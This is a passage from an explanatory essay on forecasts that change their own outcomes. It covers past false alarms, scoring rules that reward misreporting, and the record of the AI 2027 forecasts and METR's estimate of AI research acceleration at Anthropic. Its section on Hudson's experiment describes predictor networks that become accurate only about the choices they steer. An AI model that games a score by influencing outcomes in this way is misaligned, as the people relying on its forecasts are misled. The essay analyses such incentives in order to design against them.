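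The warning had also become more alarming as it moved up the government. Sencer's memo described a strong possibility of widespread swine flu. Califano's predecessor, David Mathews, later wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. A stated probability would have been harder to exaggerate unnoticed.

People often blame the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign for later distrust of vaccines and health officials. It is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect because the vaccine itself injured people, so someone who trusted the CDC less in 1977 might have been angry about the forecast, the paralysis or both. The CDC's director, David Sencer, lost his job over the false alarm, which makes the campaign a clearer example of accountability than of lost credibility.

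### The pandemic declaration of 2009

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine flu, a new H1N1 virus. This time the virus spread around the world, but it was much milder than many governments had planned for. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. In 2012 Dawood and colleagues estimated that about 280,000 people had died in the first year, including people who were never tested. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than six million people.

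In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Critics noticed that shortly before declaring the pandemic, the WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". They suspected it had lowered the threshold for a pandemic to help vaccine manufacturers.

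Fineberg, who had investigated the 1976 affair, chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's response. In 2011 the committee reported no evidence of commercial influence on the decision and said that severity had never been part of the WHO's formal definition of a pandemic. But it criticised the WHO for lacking a good measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

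The WHO's pandemic declaration was correct by the organization's definition, which concerned how far the virus had spread. Many people took the word "pandemic" as a forecast of mass death and judged the declaration by the deaths that followed. The WHO was partly responsible, because its website had encouraged that reading. It was less at fault than the American officials who warned in 1976 of a pandemic that did not happen.

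Neither the Harvard review nor Fineberg's committee tracked the same people's trust before and after the event. Their evidence is good for understanding how officials made decisions, but it can't show how many people ignored the next warning because of the last one.

### Warnings that may have worked

Hardly any of this research deals with forecasters whose warnings may have prevented the harm. Sheltering in a basement has no effect on a tornado, and salting a road does not change the temperature, so people can see that the danger would have passed anyway. People who went into lockdown after Report 9 could not be sure of this, because their own behaviour affected the number of deaths.

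A heeded warning may therefore not reduce a forecaster's credibility by the same modest amount as false alarms did in the tornado and road-salting research. The loss could be smaller if people remember that they acted and make allowances. It could also be larger, because a lockdown is far more disruptive than a few minutes in a basement and people may resent a precaution that seems to have been unnecessary.

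There is also little evidence on whether forecasters can regain trust by explaining that the response averted the harm. The closest experiment is Gretton and colleagues' second, but participants read the explanation before they heard about the changes, and it covered why advice changes rather than what a precaution had achieved. An explanation given after the harm fails to occur is easier to dismiss as an excuse. The Y2K debate is also discouraging, because the people who made the repairs have been explaining this for a quarter of a century and have changed hardly anyone's mind.

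Researchers could test this with a modified road-salting task. Participants would run an imaginary town threatened by an epidemic, where closing the schools would make an outbreak less likely. Everyone would get the same warning, close the schools and see no outbreak. The researchers would then tell some participants that a similar town had kept its schools open and had an outbreak, tell others that the similar town had kept its schools open and had no outbreak, and tell the rest nothing.

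On the figures used earlier, participants who heard nothing about the open town would cut their trust from 50% to 48% if they judged the forecaster fairly, but to 18% if they forgot about the closure. News of an outbreak in the open town should raise trust, and news that it had stayed healthy should lower it further. The researchers should also give participants real money and let them choose whether to spend it on heeding the next warning, because trust ratings don't reliably predict behaviour. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, the 40% threshold produced the highest average trust but the lowest average compliance.

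## How to reward honesty when the forecast moves the outcome

Good forecasting can earn trust, and an employer can also reward it by tying a forecaster's pay or promotion to her Brier score. This works well for weather forecasts, because she cannot expect to improve her score by publishing a figure she does not believe. But when people react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome, she can often expect a better score from publishing such a figure.

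### What the Brier score rewards

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is q and publishes p. The Brier score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is her squared error. The second measures how unpredictable the rain is, and it is largest when q is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. Since she cannot change the weather, she can reduce only the first term, which is zero when she publishes p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score.

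If the forecast changes q, the second term changes too, and the forecaster may gain by accepting some error in exchange for a more predictable outcome. In the earlier epidemic example, the chance after publication is 0.9 − 0.5p. Putting this in place of q gives an expected score of

(1.5p − 0.9)² + (0.9 − 0.5p)(0.1 + 0.5p) = 2p² − 2.3p + 0.9.

Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest where its slope, 4p − 2.3, is zero. The agency therefore gets its best score by publishing 0.575, although the chance will then be 0.6125.

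Now take a bank whose chance of failing rises with the forecast, to 0.2 + 0.5p. The expected score is

(0.5p − 0.2)² + (0.2 + 0.5p)(0.8 − 0.5p) = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The p² terms cancel, leaving a score that gets worse as p rises. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 0, although the bank will then have a 20% chance of failing. The table compares the best-scoring forecasts with the consistent ones, which match the chance that results from publishing them.

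| Case | Published | Chance afterwards | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, best score | 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.0014 | 0.2373 | 0.2388 |
| Epidemic, consistent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bank, best score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Bank, consistent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The distortion is slight for the epidemic and large for the bank. The bank's customers may welcome the false reassurance because it halves the chance of failure, but this benefit is a matter of luck. If the chance of failure were 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected score would be 0.3 − 0.1p, and the forecaster would do best to declare failure certain. That would raise the chance of failure from 0.6, under the consistent forecast, to 0.8.

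*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a worse case, in a hospital. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care and has an expected score of 0.13 (lower is better). A prediction slightly above 70% would save most of these patients but score about 0.41.

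### Changing the scoring rule

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, the public could react in ways that make some other forecast score better than the only consistent one. They also show that if the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth possibilities, the best-scoring forecast will almost never be exactly consistent, unless it rules out some outcome.

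How wrong the forecast can be depends on the forecaster's influence, which is how far the true chance moves for each point of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most this influence multiplied by the distance between the forecast and one half. In the epidemic example, the influence is 0.5 and the best-scoring forecast is 0.075 from one half, so the error can be at most 0.0375, and it equals that limit. The error is therefore small when the forecaster has little influence or the best-scoring forecast is close to one half.

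For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues give a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as anyone likes to the true chance, provided somebody knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence. The difficulty is that the penalty for a small misstatement grows exponentially with the published probability p, in proportion to e^(Kp). The largest possible error is the influence divided by K, so limiting the error to one percentage point when the influence is 0.5 requires a K of 50. The penalty for the same small misstatement is then about 4,000 times as large at a probability of two-thirds as at one half.

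Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody could realistically pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has similarly uneven stakes. When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, as in a bank run, such a rule also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest of them. She may therefore choose the forecast that causes a run, even while reporting the chance of one almost perfectly.

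Even this solution fails when there are three or more outcomes. If an agency has to give separate probabilities for no epidemic, a mild one and a severe one, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error as small as the government likes. The unavoidable error shrinks with the forecaster's influence, so it matters less for an obscure forecaster than for a famous one. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the published and true probabilities averaged 0.10, equivalent to getting two of the five probabilities wrong by about seven percentage points each.

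Employers could instead stop rewarding forecasters for the effect of their own forecasts. Each year, the employer could ask for the forecast that best matches the chance that last year's forecast produced. In the epidemic example, an agency that starts at 0.9 would move to 0.45, then 0.675, then about 0.56, halving its distance from 0.6 each time. This method works only if similar epidemics recur and the public does not overreact. If the true chance moved by more than one percentage point for each percentage point change in the forecast, the forecasts would swing further apart instead of settling.

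Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, produce nearly consistent forecasts if each trader has little weight. But traders can cheat in other ways. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a 2017 poll from an unknown firm that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. Traders on the betting site PredictIt had probably invented the poll. The price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and Kid Rock said he would take a "hard look" at running.

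### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a fine for forecasters whom auditors catch misreporting, and assumes that the expected fine grows with the distance between the published figure and the true one. Adding such a fine to an ordinary score reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. In the bank example, suppose the expected fine is half the squared distance from 0.4. The best forecast then rises from 0 to 0.3. A fine ten times as large raises it to 0.39. However large the fine, the forecaster does best slightly below 0.4, because a very small lie improves the score by more than it raises the expected fine.

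Chan proposes dropping the score and paying a fixed salary. The forecaster then can't gain by moving the outcome, and she minimises the expected fine by being honest. Many official forecasters already have half of this arrangement, since their salary doesn't depend on the outcome.

The other half is harder, because auditors who knew the true chance would not need a forecaster. Chan acknowledges that a false figure may look as plausible as the true one. Auditors can more easily compare what the forecaster published with what she believed, for example by reading internal estimates and emails. That would catch an agency that privately expected 0.6 and published 0.9. It would not catch honest incompetence, and a fixed salary gives nobody a reason to work harder on the estimate. The auditors would also have to decide which figure counts as honest, since 0.9 is the correct forecast if nobody reacts.

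### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also try to avoid the feedback by giving a separate probability for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the response, with no hidden cause influencing both the response and the outcome. Under these conditions, a correct conditional forecast exists even when no correct unconditional forecast does.

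A forecast conditional only on school closures is therefore not enough if it also frightens people into avoiding restaurants. The condition has to include restaurant visits and anything else people change because they read the forecast.

Even when the condition is complete, ordinary scores can reward lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work on decision-making, restated here for an epidemic. Suppose the chance of a severe epidemic is 50% if the government closes schools and 75% if it leaves them open, and the government will choose whichever option the forecaster rates as safer. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the schools close, and her expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A dishonest forecaster reports 75% for open schools but 80% for closed ones. The schools stay open, so the false 80% is never tested, and her expected score improves to 0.75 × 0.25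 = 0.19.

The problem also affects markets in which forecasters earn money by correcting each other. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind 40%. An expert knows that the figure for wind is right but that solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

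### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward accuracy on every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker picks by lottery and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen option. The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

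In the epidemic example, the government might promise to take the safer-looking option nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. If the forecaster's score on the chosen option is divided by the probability of choosing it, her expected score is the sum of her expected scores on both options. Honesty gives 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Claiming 80% for closed schools adds an error of 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.53, so lying now makes her expected score worse.

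The drawback is that one time in ten the government leaves the schools open even though it believes closing them is safer. This raises the average chance of a severe epidemic from 50% to 52.5%. If a severe epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the lottery causes 2,500 extra deaths on average. The government could reduce the chance of the worse option to one in a thousand, which would lower that average to 25. But it would then have to multiply the forecaster's score by a thousand whenever that option came up.

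No government would let a lottery decide how to respond to a disaster, such as whether to evacuate a town below an erupting volcano. Forecasters would expect the government to abandon the lottery once the forecasts were in, so the promise of a lottery would not keep them honest. Random choice is more realistic for small, repeated decisions in which either option is tolerable, such as which of two reminder letters a clinic should send.

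Another way to avoid the lottery is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay her according to how things turn out, so that she has no reason to recommend the worse option. Boeken and colleagues show that the decision-maker can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as it is too small to make the expert prefer a worse but more predictable option. Paying by outcome requires a formula for how good each outcome is. If the formula counts deaths but leaves out lost schooling, the expert will recommend closing schools too readily. Setting the bonus requires some idea of how much the options differ, which is part of what the government wanted the expert to find out.

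Their other remedy is to remove unpredictability from the score, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering people towards outcomes that are easy to predict. This requires several comparable cases. Suppose an agency gives 100 similar towns a 90% chance of an epidemic, the towns react, and 45 have one. The squared gap between forecast and frequency is 0.45² = 0.2025. Subtracting an allowance for chance variation, 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 99 = 0.0025, leaves a score of 0.20. A forecast of 60% that still held after the towns reacted would score zero on average.

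The method is promising for events that happen in many places, such as seasonal flu and hospital admissions, as long as one town's outbreak does not cause the next. It cannot be used on a single pandemic, because estimating the allowance requires at least two cases of each response. It removes the reward for lying about the rejected option but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate about it.

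### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy, which he first circulated in 2024, is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each one her own score minus the average score of her rivals. An easy case raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the government towards one.

Suppose one forecaster repeats the lie that closing schools would make an epidemic 80% likely, while her rival honestly says 50%. In one version of the scheme, the government believes the more favourable forecast for each option. It closes the schools, and the liar scores 0.09 worse than her rival on average. If both lie, either can do better by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that when no forecaster can do better by changing strategy alone, the government takes the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. He also proves that if the government always takes the option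 it prefers and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve that result.

The same idea solves the problem in the bank example. If the public reacts to the average of two forecasts and one forecaster publishes 0.4, the other expects to lose by 0.5(p − 0.4)² if she publishes p. She therefore does best by publishing 0.4 too. If she instead published the false reassurance that scored best for a lone forecaster, she would expect to lose by 0.08.

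Hudson tested the scheme by training small neural networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for an artificial decision-maker. Networks trained with an ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action, because they influenced the choice, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When networks competed, both accuracy and results continued to rise. Hudson, like Oesterheld and colleagues, is mainly interested in AI systems that people might use only for predictions, which could easily compete against copies of themselves.

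Human forecasters fit the theory less well, because the proofs assume that all the competitors have the same information. Real forecasters have different data and make different mistakes, so a government that believed the most favourable forecast for each option would tend to choose the one whose risks somebody had underestimated most. Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the government can use the average of their forecasts instead, which is safer. Forecasters would also need a salary, since they can expect to earn nothing from the competition when everyone is honest.

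All these schemes also assume that forecasters care only about their reward. Someone who warns of a disaster usually cares whether it happens, and may accept a bad score to prevent it. Others may have money at stake in the outcome. Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks experts about extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood defences. They find that a city with a large enough budget can make it too expensive for an outsider to bribe the experts. It is much harder to pay experts enough to outweigh their own wish to prevent a disaster.

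### Blame for misses and for false alarms

Few governments use any of these formulas. Accountability mostly means an inquiry after something has gone wrong. In a 2011 article on American intelligence agencies, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers called the result "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for connecting too much when the agencies claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

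An agency blamed for missing an attack can start raising the alarm on weaker evidence, and one blamed for a false alarm can start waiting for stronger evidence. Neither change makes the agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers wanted politicians from both parties to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, and to keep how likely a threat is separate from how much each kind of mistake matters. The agencies could then use those measures to test which methods of selecting and training analysts worked.

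An Italian case shows how severe the blame for a miss can be. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes alarmed the city of L'Aquila, and a local technician claimed he could predict larger ones from radon gas. On 31 March, scientists and officials met there to discuss the risk. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

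Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They accused them of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody could have done. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left their houses after a tremor, and relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of what the experts had said.

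In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

The appeal court reasonably distinguished De Bernardinis from the scientists. His statement was wrong when he made it, whether or not an earthquake followed, because a swarm of tremors slightly raises the chance of a large one. The scientists had correctly said that a large earthquake was unlikely. They can fairly be criticised for not correcting him in public, but that failure is much less serious than manslaughter.

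The original verdict would have given experts a reason to warn too often. Someone who expects a punishment 99 times as heavy for a missed disaster as for a false alarm can minimize the expected punishment by warning whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If experts face prison for a missed disaster and nothing for a false alarm, their safest choice is to warn every day, and the public will learn nothing from the warnings. Forecasters have also been punished for false alarms, as when the head of the CDC lost his job over the swine flu warning of 1976.

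### Sealed forecasts

Keeping a forecast secret until the outcome is known stops it from affecting that outcome. The forecaster can leave it with a notary, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing about the contents but later proves that nobody has altered them. The ordinary Brier score then works again, and nobody can claim that the forecast prevented the disaster.

The obvious drawback of keeping a warning secret is that nobody can act on it. An agency could publish a warning and seal a second forecast of what will happen once people have reacted. In the epidemic example, it would publish 0.9 and seal 0.45. But if its pay depended on the accuracy of the sealed forecast, it would do best to publish 0, so that nobody took precautions, and seal 0.9. Its expected score, where lower is better, would be 0.09, compared with 0.25 if it gave the warning. The sealed forecasts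 therefore have to come from people who have no say in the public one.

Sealed forecasts also make cherry-picking easy. A comment on the *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* article retells a legend about a swindler who tells half of a long mailing list that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. After enough rounds, someone on the list thinks he is never wrong. A forecaster could do the same by sealing contradictory forecasts and opening only the correct ones, so someone independent has to count all the envelopes and open every one.

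### Published records

A public register of past forecasts would make it harder for forecasters to forget their failures, and would help audiences form their first opinion of a warner, which matters so much later. Its main drawback is that forecasters who want a good record will avoid hard questions. The same article notes that one of Tetlock's rules for his best forecasters is to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help. That is sensible for an individual, but it may leave nobody forecasting the events a government most needs to know about. According to another comment, organisers of a forecasting tournament reduced the problem by giving people the group's median score on questions they skipped.

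A good record also increases a forecaster's influence, which makes her later public forecasts harder to score. If she has twenty years of accurate forecasts, her warning of a bank run might cause the run, while the same warning from an unknown blogger would change nothing. Her record should therefore be based mainly on short-range or sealed forecasts.

### Separating the forecaster from the advocate

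A government could also have one office estimate the chance of a disaster under each response, and another recommend what to do and try to persuade the public. Forecasters would then no longer have to balance honesty against effectiveness, as Schneider felt climate scientists had to. In L'Aquila the two jobs were mixed. In a phone call, the head of civil protection had described the experts' meeting as a media operation to calm the public, so the scientists were helping to deliver a message that officials had chosen before they met.

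Separating forecasters from advocates does not stop the public from reacting to the forecast. An independent office whose pay depended on its Brier score would still gain by publishing 0.575 instead of 0.6, so its staff should have fixed salaries and face audits of their working papers. Separation would also add delay, which matters when an epidemic doubles every few days. Advocates could still quote only the most frightening or most comforting of the office's figures, so the forecasters would have to be free to correct the advocates publicly, even when that weakened a campaign the forecasters privately supported.

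## Forecasts of AI capability and the record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI systems will take over AI research and also advocates that companies and governments slow that research down. Since April 2025 it has published its forecast dates, moved them both earlier and later, and bet money on them, so outsiders can follow its record more closely than most forecasters' records.

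*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story that describes month by month how AI might develop. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate most of its research by the middle of 2027. Its progress becomes ten times as fast, and it ends up with a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that can do all parts of AI research. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

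### Which date, and whose

The project has since forecast several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. The table also includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

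| Published | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario's five authors | AGI | 2027 as the most likely year, with somewhat later medians |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (median) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 (median) |
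| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress by much |
| November 2026 | The same six | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be much earlier than her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

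Within weeks of the scenario's publication, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explained that the project's medians were later than 2027. One reason was that a market crash, a war over Taiwan or public unrest could each cause a delay. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66%, but a story about the most likely course of events would include none of them. The explanation did not appear at the top of the scenario's page until November 2025, by which time many readers had taken the title as the forecast.

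In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for AI coding autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s. His median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The timelines had become longer, but comparing a most likely year with a later median exaggerated the change. Later that month the AI Futures Project published a clarification subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

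The next revisions moved the forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their estimates slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 said in a headline that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his position (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026), much as the Daily Wire once said of Ferguson.

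Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. A forecaster who uses all her evidence cannot predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expected to move to an earlier date, she should already have done so. Revisions in both directions fit this standard better than repeated postponements that always keep the date two years away.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a sharper criticism on his blog, thezvi. He agrees with the direction of the November revision but thinks that anyone it surprised should have revised months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the acceleration in public. Six weeks before, in the documentation for one of its models, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

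The forecasters had also disagreed among themselves from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines research behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, but few headlines mentioned its longer forecast.

### Grades and bets

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a milestone due two years after publication would arrive about 13 months late.

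One of the worst grades was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the people who use it. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment on its blog that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had not yet published an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Actual uplift in late 2025 was about what the project had assumed for the start of the year, so the project suggested that the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

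Uplift did grow during the year, so the explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Forecasting a date requires knowing both the starting point and the rate of growth, and the project had the starting point wrong. The project also assessed its own work, although it did publish an unflattering result.

The bets have outside judges. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the scenario's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. The project could expect to profit only if it thought the milestone was more than 50% likely.

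Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would be judged less accurate in April 2028 than Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. Kulveit needs an 89% chance of winning to break even, while the project needs only 11%, so its acceptance of the bet is little evidence of its confidence. The possible judges include Mowshowitz, Tetlock and the three best AI systems available at the time.

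The AI 2027 team complained that most bets people offered them depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028. They asked instead for conditional bets on what would happen if it did explode. They also made one forecast about the public's response, that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. A forecaster who predicts little public reaction will find it harder to claim later that the reaction caused the rest of the forecast to fail.

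Early critics found a weakness in the modelling. Peter Johnson pointed out that one of the project's two methods assumed progress would accelerate so strongly that it would predict AGI within a few years even if AI had started out as "a sloth with an abacus". The project admitted building this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but replied that the method was never meant for such starting points and that the project had relied more on the other one.

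### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

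The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网 reports that the best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" the old rate for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

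METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and could not yet make the most important contributions alone, though they saw "signs of life".

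Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity has accompanied only a doubling of overall progress. But they may well have been wrong. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

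### From one report to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives the same answer. The extra speed is 0.9, four-fifths of that is about 0.7, and adding this to the normal rate of 1 gives 1.7. The same calculation gives only 1.3 with the 1.4 that METR found for all developers together. The project estimates that a factor of 1.7 puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

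They then used several methods to turn this into a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
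| Run the project's main model and keep only the runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If METR overestimated the acceleration or Anthropic's staff overrated their own productivity, several of the dates would be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

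Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the project's August model gave less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November. So either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if the factor was that large, and a 10% chance if it was not. Starting from 4%, the probability of a factor that large rises to only 20%. A reader who trusted the model less and started from 20% would reach 60%. The last row of the table leaves out this step, because it treats METR's estimate as correct and excludes every run inconsistent with it.

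Lifland and colleagues have reason to distrust their model, which they now think was wrong and have begun to examine. But because the model failed so badly in August, it is also a weak basis for predicting an exact month in 2027.

### Naam's minutes and METR's years

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that all such forecasts rely too much on tests. He uses records published by OpenAI and Google of how well AI does real tasks inside the companies. Both companies sort the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Naam finds that the longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time would take a person about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

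Estimates from test scores are roughly six hours for Google's models and nine hours for OpenAI's, which are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that the gap grew between June and October 2026, because performance on OpenAI's real tasks improved much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

Part of the gap arises because the test estimates use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that leaves a factor of about three for OpenAI and four for Google, which is about two more doublings. Rapid growth would soon close that gap, so Naam's stronger evidence is that growth on real tasks has been slow.

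AI's success rate on the tasks staff give it is also an imperfect measure of progress, because staff may hand over harder tasks as the systems improve. The rate could then stay flat while the systems got much better. A fixed set of tests avoids this problem but leaves out the vague instructions and missing information of ordinary work.

Naam and METR can both be right. Someone who checks an AI system's work every 15 minutes might still finish a project in half the time, and METR found that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without those checks. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against the forecast for 2027 than against METR's estimate of what has already happened.

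One way to test the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is to track the length of task that AI at OpenAI can do. That length would have to double about every six weeks to go from sixteen minutes to a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, by the end of 2027. A superhuman AI researcher might not need to reach exactly 160 hours, but if the figure is below an hour in the summer of 2027, the forecast will be hard to defend.

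Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out one of these inputs, training compute, but Anthropic removed the evidence for this from the public report.

### Evidence the public cannot see

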